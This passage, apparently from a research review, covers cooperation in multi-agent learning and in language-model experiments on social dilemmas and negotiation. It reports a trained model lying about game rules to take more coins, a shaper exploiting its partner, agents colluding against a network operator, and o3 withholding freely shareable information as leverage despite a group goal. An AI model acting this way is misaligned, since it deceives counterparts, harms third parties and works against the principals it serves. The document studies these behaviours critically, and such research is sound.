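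In a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, an independent learner that faced DUOS ended up cooperating in 93 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16 per cent. When the games were replayed with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds, so the higher rate had come from the way DUOS changed its strategy over time. Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds over 50 matches, and in nearly all rounds by the end, even if they came from different training runs.

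DUOS's cooperation with copies of itself does not show that self-interest was enough to produce it. In training games between two copies, the researchers credited each with the average of their payoffs. Each copy therefore gave the other's payoff the same weight as its own, so DUOS faced no dilemma in these games.

Lee and colleagues tested unfamiliar pairings by holding tournaments in five games. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In Chicken, a player who drives straight beats one who swerves, but both get nothing if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare is safer. The table gives scores from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, excluding games between copies of the same entrant.

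| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Independent learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

In Chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS drove straight and DUOS did not yield, so they mostly crashed. The independent learner scored higher than all three. Lee and colleagues suggest that SHAPER and M-FOS had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against independent learners. Two shapers therefore do not always cooperate, and the outcome depends a lot on whether they trained against other shapers. In the coin game, DUOS did not shape its partners, because the search had in effect produced an ordinary learning rule.

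All of these methods have been tested mainly in games between two agents. Morri and colleagues chose pairs so that an agent would know who defected and could punish that agent. Suppose instead that three departments share their idle machines. The lender still loses 1, and the other two split the benefit of 2 equally. Forecasting's agent lends as often as the other two do on average, while the third department's agent ignores what others do. If speech recognition's agent lends 0.1 more often, it loses 0.1 but gets back only 0.05, because forecasting's agent lends only 0.05 more often in return. A single reciprocator therefore can't make lending worthwhile. If the third agent reciprocates in the same way, it and forecasting's agent each eventually lend 0.1 more often, and speech recognition's agent gets back 0.2. A shaper in a larger group thus depends on other reciprocators, unless it can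 help or punish each partner separately.

### Language models that shape and are shaped

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted model-free shaping to a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. One copy, the shaper, received a written count of all past outcomes and updated its parameters only after five episodes of 20 rounds. The other copy saw only the previous round and updated after every episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners averaged 1 each, the payoff for mutual defection, while a shaper averaged 3.96 over five runs and its partner 0.10. Two ordinary learners had averaged 2 in Chicken, but a shaper averaged 2.98 and its partner 1.01. The results were similar against partners that initially cooperated much more or much less.

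This is harsher than the extortion described in theory, which leaves the victim a reason to cooperate. The partner could have secured a payoff of 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep the partner cooperating, then slowly stopped cooperating, and the partner's learning did not correct for the change.

Shaping also helped both sides in some games. In Stag Hunt, ordinary learners averaged 1.30, and nine runs in ten ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, both averaged 3.96. Cooperating was in the shaper's own interest, so it only had to get its partner to cooperate too. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, where the shaper's payoffs were changed so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the shaper averaged 5.88 and its partner 2.86. An agent that already wants mutual cooperation can therefore teach it to a selfish partner, but this result is not evidence that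 a selfish shaper would choose to do so.

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train language models that would cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first trained models from several families to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games, and all of them learned to play greedily. In one game, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then each proposes how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten coins in total, they receive coins in proportion to what they asked for. They do best over time by telling the truth and letting the player with the winning hand take everything, since each wins half the time.

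The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways, with eight runs of each, and paired the resulting agents. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent trained on | Second agent trained on | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
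| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards did best with each other, but greedy agents exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did somewhat less well with each other but were protected from greedy agents. A new agent trained specifically to maximise its own reward against them also failed to exploit them, because its best reply was to cooperate. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the other two games.

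The method is fragile, though. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train with the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, broke down into malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agent's advantages, which a rival company would be unlikely to supply. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their tournaments because it failed their check against its published results.

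### Steering a partner that cannot retaliate

Shapers reach cooperation by working out how the other agent will respond to incentives, so they use its behaviour only as tactical information. A pure bargainer with enough computing power would do the same. Several of these experiments in effect apply the test of weakening the other side, by replacing a partner that retaliates with one that does not. With such a partner, DUOS switched from mutual cooperation to exploitation. In a game of dividing items whose values both sides knew, Advantage Alignment agents scored an average of 110 with each other. With a partner that always cooperated, they averaged 134 and the partner got 103.

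In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Advantage Alignment agents kept cooperating with a partner that never defected, although defecting would have given them a higher reward. They may never have discovered that it would cooperate whatever they did, which is a simpler explanation than consideration for the partner. Advantage Alignment agents cooperate with one another from the first round, and until somebody defects, an unconditional cooperator behaves exactly as they do.

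A partner can still benefit from being steered. An independent learner earned 1.46 with a LOLA agent and 1.01 with another independent learner. The standard learner that Morri and colleagues paired with their switching agent tripled its payoff. By contrast, the gemma shaper's partner lost nearly everything. A partner is protected by its ability to withdraw cooperation when the terms get worse, regardless of the merits of its case.

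In Trust-and-Split, honest messages revealed little about an agent's intentions. The greedy models truthfully announced their hands and then tried to take all the coins. Another model, trained to maximise its reward against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to lie when lying increased its reward. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the opponent should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B gave way without checking the claim, which it could have refuted from the rules of the game.

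## Experiments: language models in social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues trained their language models on the same games they used for testing. Most people who use a language model as an agent don't train it themselves. They describe the situation in a prompt and let the model choose. Researchers have tested released models on the standard social dilemmas in this way and found cooperation rates from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model, the prompt and the rules of the game.

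### Forgiving early models

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each game the opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied between games from 0 to 1. They instructed the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. They also asked the models about the rules, the history and the score, and the models answered most types of question with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

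Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and they seldom retaliated against opponents who defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

The models lost points by forgiving, because an opponent that plays at random does not respond to cooperation and the best reply is to defect every time. But the models did not have this information, and forgiveness is sensible towards a partner who might respond to it. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, point out that defection can maximise a player's payoff even in a repeated game, especially if the other player always cooperates and both know the number of rounds. High cooperation rates may therefore reflect poor play as well as goodwill.

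### Models trained to reason

Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested how this affects cooperation. They began with a one-round, four-player public-goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps or contributes all of them. Contributions double and all four players split them equally, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50, while each of the other three gains 50.

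OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately, but in 33 when the researchers made it write out 15 steps first. In a separate test, they asked it to reflect on its first answer and respond again, and cooperation fell by 58 per cent.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of two single-round games.

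| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public-goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude's cooperation rate hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning. The Claude pair also best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways. A developer's other training choices therefore seem to matter at least as much as reasoning.

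The researchers also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public-goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, overall cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 as the GPT-4o agents contributed less and less. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in these mixed groups, so a user who compared the models only within a group could easily miss that groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

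Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public-goods game and received 20 tokens each per round. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each group's contributions grew by 60 per cent before its members split them. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target.

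Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the study this design follows. The other three conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 and gave five or fewer in 51 per cent. The conventional models all rewarded more than they punished, whereas people had punished more than they rewarded.

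OpenAI's o3-mini is an exception to the rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But at the high setting the agents earned only 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishments probably explain the shortfall, since each destroys 4 tokens in total.

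### Wording and familiar games

Neither study gave the models a goal, but in one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o ended its list of reasoning steps with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Careful reasoning does not require self-interest, since a player who wanted the group to do well could reason just as thoroughly and contribute everything.

Li and Shirado suggest, only as a possible explanation, that training on human feedback makes a model's quick answers generous, while reasoning techniques come partly from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation is that textbooks usually solve these games for a self-interested player, so a model that reasons step by step may adopt the self-interested goal along with the method.

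Researchers try to limit the effect of models' familiarity with these games. Li and Shirado had models play a game for ten rounds without telling them it would repeat, because the models might have read that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. Other researchers remove the names of the games and moves, but a model may still recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) places social dilemmas in realistic moral situations, building on earlier evidence that context can change a model's decisions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) used prompts that matched established experiments with people. It found that open-source models generally cooperated more than people did, so not all models now defect by default. When an agent knew that its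 partner would change between rounds, several models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for people.

### Four games and four cooperation mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, the largest comparison of ways to induce cooperation, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told every model to maximise its own total points. A model that defects in a single round is therefore following the prompt, and the experiment tests whether models start cooperating once a change in the rules makes cooperation profitable.

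The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. They played in almost every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts did not name the games and gave the moves labels such as A0 and A1. There were four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the lending game.
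- In the public-goods game, three players had 1 point each, and contributions grew by half before the players split them.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that number of points. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Both can have 5, but naming 4 against 5 brings 6, and self-interested players undercut each other until both name 2.
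- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a second player, who decides whether to share the return. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If the second player keeps the return, he gets 20 and the investor nothing. Keeping it is better for him whatever the investor does, so a self-interested investor entrusts nothing and both end with 4.

The researchers combined each game with four cooperation mechanisms. Under repetition, a pair had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw what their new partner had done in its last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Mediation and contracts worked as in the lending game, and the models had to design the mediator or contract themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal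 took effect if the players chose to use it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support cooperation among purely self-interested players. Whenever all players prefer an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, the game with mediation or contracts has an equilibrium that gives them the payoffs of that outcome. The same holds for repetition and the fuller reputation record if another round is likely enough. These equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that players would still want to follow their strategies whatever had happened earlier in the game, so their threats are credible.

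The proof relies on strategies like Grim, in which players return to the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from the agreed outcome. For reputation, a player counts as bad once it defects against a good player, and the others cooperate only with good players. Players need the fuller record to tell whether a partner who defected was exploiting a good player or punishing a bad one. The proof also assumes the record goes back to the beginning. With records of limited length, like the three rounds in the experiment, the researchers prove only that cooperation can be an ordinary equilibrium, which may rest on threats nobody would want to carry out.

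The theorem does not rule out bad outcomes, since universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. The experiment shows which equilibrium the models come closer to.

### What the mechanisms achieved

The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection for models that earn more.

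| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public-goods game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 89 | 33 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 4 | 67 | 17 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 2 | 43 | 10 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 81 | 47 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 80 | 100 |

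In the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, these figures are also the percentage of cooperative moves. In the trust game, they can overstate cooperation because they measure only how often the investor entrusted the money. Once the money is entrusted, the average payoff is 10 whether or not the second player shares the return.

Without a mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and about 20 per cent of the time in the public-goods game. Li and Shirado found rates of 95 and 96 per cent for GPT-4o, but they stated no goal and let it answer directly. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that modern models defect whether or not they are reasoning models. However, the evidence for models that do not reason at all is thin, because the researchers asked GPT-4o and Qwen to reason step by step. They required only one version of Gemini to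 answer without reasoning, and they also told it to maximise its own points.

Contracts worked best on average, followed by mediation, repetition and reputation. Their lead came mainly from the public-goods game. Under 94 per cent of the contracts proposed there, players did at least as well by contributing as by keeping, whatever the others did, so those who had accepted such a contract had an easy decision. Mediation was harder for the players, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

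A contract can also move points from one player to another, so one player can do badly even when the average across players is good. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 for full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between runs, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

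Changing partners removed much of the gain from repetition. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 77 per cent with a fixed partner to 41 per cent with changing partners whose record was visible. Cooperation was lower with the fuller record, which the theory requires. Under reputation, models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so a few defectors could set off a long chain of retaliation. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which neither a cooperative party nor a pure bargainer has an obvious reason to do.

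The researchers then varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. With changing partners and the simpler record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as this chance rose from 70 to 90 per cent, even though a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable. With fixed partners the chance made little difference. That is not good evidence that the models failed to calculate what cooperation was worth to them, because a pure bargainer playing Grim would not have changed its behaviour either. In this game, Grim makes cooperation worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent, and every value the researchers tried was higher. A chance of 40 per cent would have been a better test.

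Some failures came from mistakes rather than selfishness. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium in a stag hunt, where cooperating is in a player's own interest if the other player cooperates. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one move was best, then picked a move at random to stay unpredictable.

### Selection for higher payoffs

If users switch to models that earn more, the mix of models will change. Tewolde and colleagues calculated how, using the payoffs they had already recorded. They started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more against the current mix.

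Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, including GPT-4o, and the average gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent of what was possible. It rose from 59 to 99 per cent with repetition, and to nearly 100 per cent with mediation or contracts. The researchers could not calculate this for reputation because the partners changed every round.

Selection can also change the ranking of models. In one run of the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, presumably because the partners it had profited from became rarer.

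No model learns or changes its behaviour in this calculation. The result is still important for anyone who wants to rely on mechanisms, because the same pressure that eliminates unconditional cooperators in a single-round game favours cooperation once the rules reward it. A population of pure bargainers that play well would produce the same result.

### The models' stated reasons

The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check each piece of reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy were the most common reasons for cooperating under the mechanisms. In the public-goods game, about 90 per cent of the reasoning mentioned the model's own payoff, and hardly any mentioned unequal payoffs or social norms. Reciprocity came up occasionally under repetition, mainly with Claude and Gemini,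 but not under reputation. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players.

Motives are hard to infer from these texts. The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so a model that gives this as its reason may only be repeating its instructions. GPT-5.2 also judged the players' reasoning, including its own. Fontana and colleagues warn that a model asked to explain a choice gives only a justification after the fact, and that a model that has misunderstood the game may make one up.

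Li and Shirado changed GPT-4o's decisions by asking it for more reasoning, so writing out steps affects the choice. But their experiment doesn't show that the reasons in the text produced the choice. GPT-4o's random moves in CoopEval show how little its stated reasons can have to do with what it chooses.

### Social personas and moral training

A user can also ask the model to behave differently without changing the rules. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2025), Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish personas. The model's behaviour matched these attitudes to some extent, especially in a dictator game played once. In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead direct the agent's attention to the long term. Reminding a pure bargainer of later rounds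 can make it cooperate without asking it to care about something else, as a persona would.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected examples or rewards. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used moral rewards to fine-tune a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward represented a duty and penalised the agent for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated. Another was utilitarian and counted both players' payoffs.

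The moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy it had acquired earlier. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to several other simple games, but these closely resembled the training game, with two players and few possible moves. Finding out how such an agent would handle a budget negotiation would require a test much less like the training.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) derives the training examples from economic theory. The researchers define a self-interested agent and a moral one, calculate which move each would prefer in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and fine-tune GPT-4o on the answers. The moral agent, *homo moralis*, considers both its own payoff and what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Suppose that in the lending game it gives the first a weight of 1 − κ and the second a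 weight of κ. Lending lowers its own payoff by 1 whatever its partner does, but each player gets 2 − 1 = 1 more if everyone lends than if everyone keeps. The agent therefore lends if κ is more than 1/2, even to someone who never lends in return.

Moral training can thus lead models to cooperate even when it is not in their interest, which no mechanism in CoopEval was meant to do. However, Backmann and colleagues cite earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. The objection that Willis and colleagues raised to prosocial rewards also applies to prompting and fine-tuning, which, as Tewolde and colleagues note, depend on users or developers who want their agents to behave ethically.

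### Advice that pays

A self-interested user has more reason to give an agent advice that raises the agent's own payoff. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested such advice with Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, which is worth 2 in total to either of them. Each pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and receive half the capacity, worth 1, so each gains 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they still receive half each but gain 0.9. Either agent could then gain more by raising its bid, since the best reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which yields about 1.21.

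When prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round, the agents moved to the equilibrium. When prompted to maximise their total payoff over several rounds, they changed their actions only slowly. The researchers then added strategic advice to the prompt. They explained that if all bidders lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. They also told the agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation with a high one. Over three successive runs of ten rounds, the agents' payoffs approached the joint optimum.

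In one round, an agent had bid 0.1 and its opponent 0.2. The agent reasoned that its gain of about 0.57 was still more than the 0.50 it had started with, and that the opponent would probably match the 0.1 bid after seeing how low it was. It therefore kept its bid at 0.1. In this reasoning, the agent uses the opponent's bid only as tactical information.

Yao and colleagues nevertheless find that fairness is central to the agents' reasoning, and they model each agent as giving a changing weight to the others' payoffs. They estimated this weight in a second game, in which two agents each choose a quantity and the price depends on the total. In equilibrium each agent would choose 5, but their combined payoff is highest when each chooses 3.75. The agents reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, the agent responded with 5. It returned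 to 3.75 after the opponent cut back to 2.5.

The agent also raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth of ten rounds. In the last round it chose exactly the quantity that maximised its own payoff, so the estimated weight on the other's payoff was zero. A pure bargainer would have behaved in much the same way.

The agents stopped cooperating when they saw only the total of all actions, even though the total was enough to calculate their payoffs. Yao and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness. But an agent that follows the advice to match and punish also has to know what each of the others did, so plain reciprocity also explains the result. Cooperation also broke down abruptly when one agent valued the goods much more than the other.

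The joint optimum in the bidding game counts only the two bidders' payoffs. The capacity is worth 2 in total however they divide it, so lower bids only shift money from the network operator to the bidders. When the agents each bid 0.1 instead of 0.5, they gain 0.8 between them, and the operator's income drops from 1 to 0.2. This is collusion, meaning cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also be used to collude.

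## Experiments: language models that negotiate

In most games used to test language models, an agent only chooses moves. An agent that negotiates also learns about the other agents' preferences and has to choose how to use that information. Researchers have recorded how models use it when they ask one another for information, sell a car or discuss a job, and in some experiments have also analysed the models' written reasoning.

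### Withholding information that is free to share

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of the same model work for one company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with some of them. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four particular pieces and earns $10,000. A public directory shows who holds what, messages are free, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. Every agent is prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others to do so.

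The best policy is to ask every holder for the missing pieces, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. The eight language models averaged between 12 and 161.

A model can fall short because it doesn't request the right pieces or because it doesn't send what others request. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In another, the agents made the requests, and the system answered each one truthfully. The agents submitted their own tasks in both versions. The table shows each model's output as a percentage of the program's. Its last column shows how often the model's private notes contained language about withholding, leverage or putting its own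 tasks first.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated | Notes with such language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 0.3 |

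OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did more than 90 per cent as well as the program when they could rely on getting answers, so they were capable of asking for pieces and submitting tasks. They did less than 20 per cent as well when they had to answer automated requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models failed mainly because they withheld information.

That conclusion fits o3 better than o3-mini. Automating the requests should not have made o3-mini worse, but its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent. It also submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95 per cent. Failing to submit a finished task is not withholding, so the number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed the model.

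Yadav and colleagues examined whether more capable models cooperate less. They measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and found almost no correlation between these ratings and output (0.16). With only eight models, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction.

### Information as a bargaining chip

Yadav and colleagues searched for set phrases in 8,807 "private thoughts" that the agents wrote over 45 runs. In one, o3 predicted that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini proposed direct swaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it was answering other agents' requests first "to build goodwill".

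All the agents had the same goal, so an agent that asked for a piece already had a good reason to get it. When o3 withheld the piece to get something in return, it was treating the request as tactical information about what the other agent might give up. This made little sense for the group, but it could make sense for an agent that cared about its own tasks if the others also sent nothing without a trade. All ten agents were copies of o3, so each may have been waiting for the others.

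Yadav and colleagues see the notes as evidence of deliberate strategy rather than misunderstanding. But in another note, o3 wrote that it would wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could "retain what I need". Senders keep a copy of what they send, so o3 seems to have misunderstood the rules. The search also counted every use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones such as a plan to leverage the directory. And the prompt's example output puts the private thoughts after the actions, so some of them may be explanations written afterwards. Still, stray keywords can't easily explain the difference between 39.3 per cent for o3 and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

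One of the three remedies the researchers then tried was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece an agent sent. It almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which suggests that o3 had been giving weight to its own revenue, although the prompt told it to maximise the group's. The bonus may also have shown the model that the company wanted it to send pieces. Another remedy, spelling out the best policy without any payment, raised o3's output by 83 per cent. It doubled GPT-5-mini's output, a larger gain than the bonus produced for that model, so some of the withholding probably happened because the agents had not worked out what the shared goal required.

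The third remedy was to hide the other agents' revenues, along with system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. Seven of the eight models completed more tasks, some only slightly more. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 per cent fewer, but its results varied too much between runs for this to be certain. Seeing a table of other agents' revenues may lead some models to compete, even when they are instructed to work together.

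### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents in that task had nothing to divide. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied a sale, where a better deal for one side is often worse for the other. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a car's price, delivery date, warranty and seven other terms. The researchers randomised how much each term mattered to each side in each trial, then told the buyer, the seller, both or neither which terms were critical, important or flexible for the other party. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both roles, in 100 negotiations per condition.

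The table shows the average results on a scale where 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

A pure bargainer who knows what the other side values should do better than one who doesn't. Here the informed buyer gained almost nothing, and when only the seller was informed, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The buyer's improvement is about three times its margin of error, but the seller's decline is small enough that it could be due to chance. These averages seem to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failed negotiations count as 0, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31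 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56.

The models had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side's priorities from its reasoning, and compared them with the true priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70 per cent of the time. Informed sellers took longer to mention the buyer's priorities, but they too were much more accurate than uninformed ones.

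The agents failed at the next step. When they changed an offer in the direction they thought the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own main priorities in the same offer. In the earlier example of February's computing capacity and the support engineer, an equal split gave each department 6 points. Suppose the head of speech recognition learns that capacity matters most to forecasting and hands over his half. Forecasting rises to 10 and he falls to 4, which raises the total from 12 to 14 but leaves him worse off. If he had asked for the engineer's time in return, each department would have had 8.

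When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior did not get a higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making each agent state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. Agreements came no closer to the best available trades. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of failed talks rose from 13 to 20 per cent. An agent could write down a sensible exchange, but the other agent then answered with a different one, and the two plans conflicted. People in laboratory experiments found good trades by making package offers and learning from the responses,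 which takes several turns.

### Giving way without being persuaded

These sellers appeared cooperative. They identified what the buyer wanted, moved towards it and did not use the information for their own profit. As a buyer, however, the same model tended to move its offers away from what it inferred the seller wanted. A general disposition to take other parties' positions seriously should have shown in both roles. More likely, the model learned from its training texts how salespeople and customers usually talk, and that salespeople are accommodating.

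The experiment also gave the agents no claims to consider. The priorities were random numbers, so a buyer who wanted a red car had no reason for it that the seller could judge strong or weak. The researchers supplied the seller's information, which was tactical from the start. A seller who gives way because the colour is listed as critical has not assessed whether the buyer ought to have it, and neither has a seller who refuses.

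Poor bargaining can also mislead an observer about power. One of the four tests in the budget example was to weaken the other side's outside option and see whether a party demands more. *LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side has more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, whatever leverage they had. Such an agent would demand no more from a weakened partner than from a strong one, so it would seem to pass the test, but only because it failed to detect that its position had improved. The test works only on agents that have shown they can use leverage when they are supposed to.

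### A tournament of written instructions

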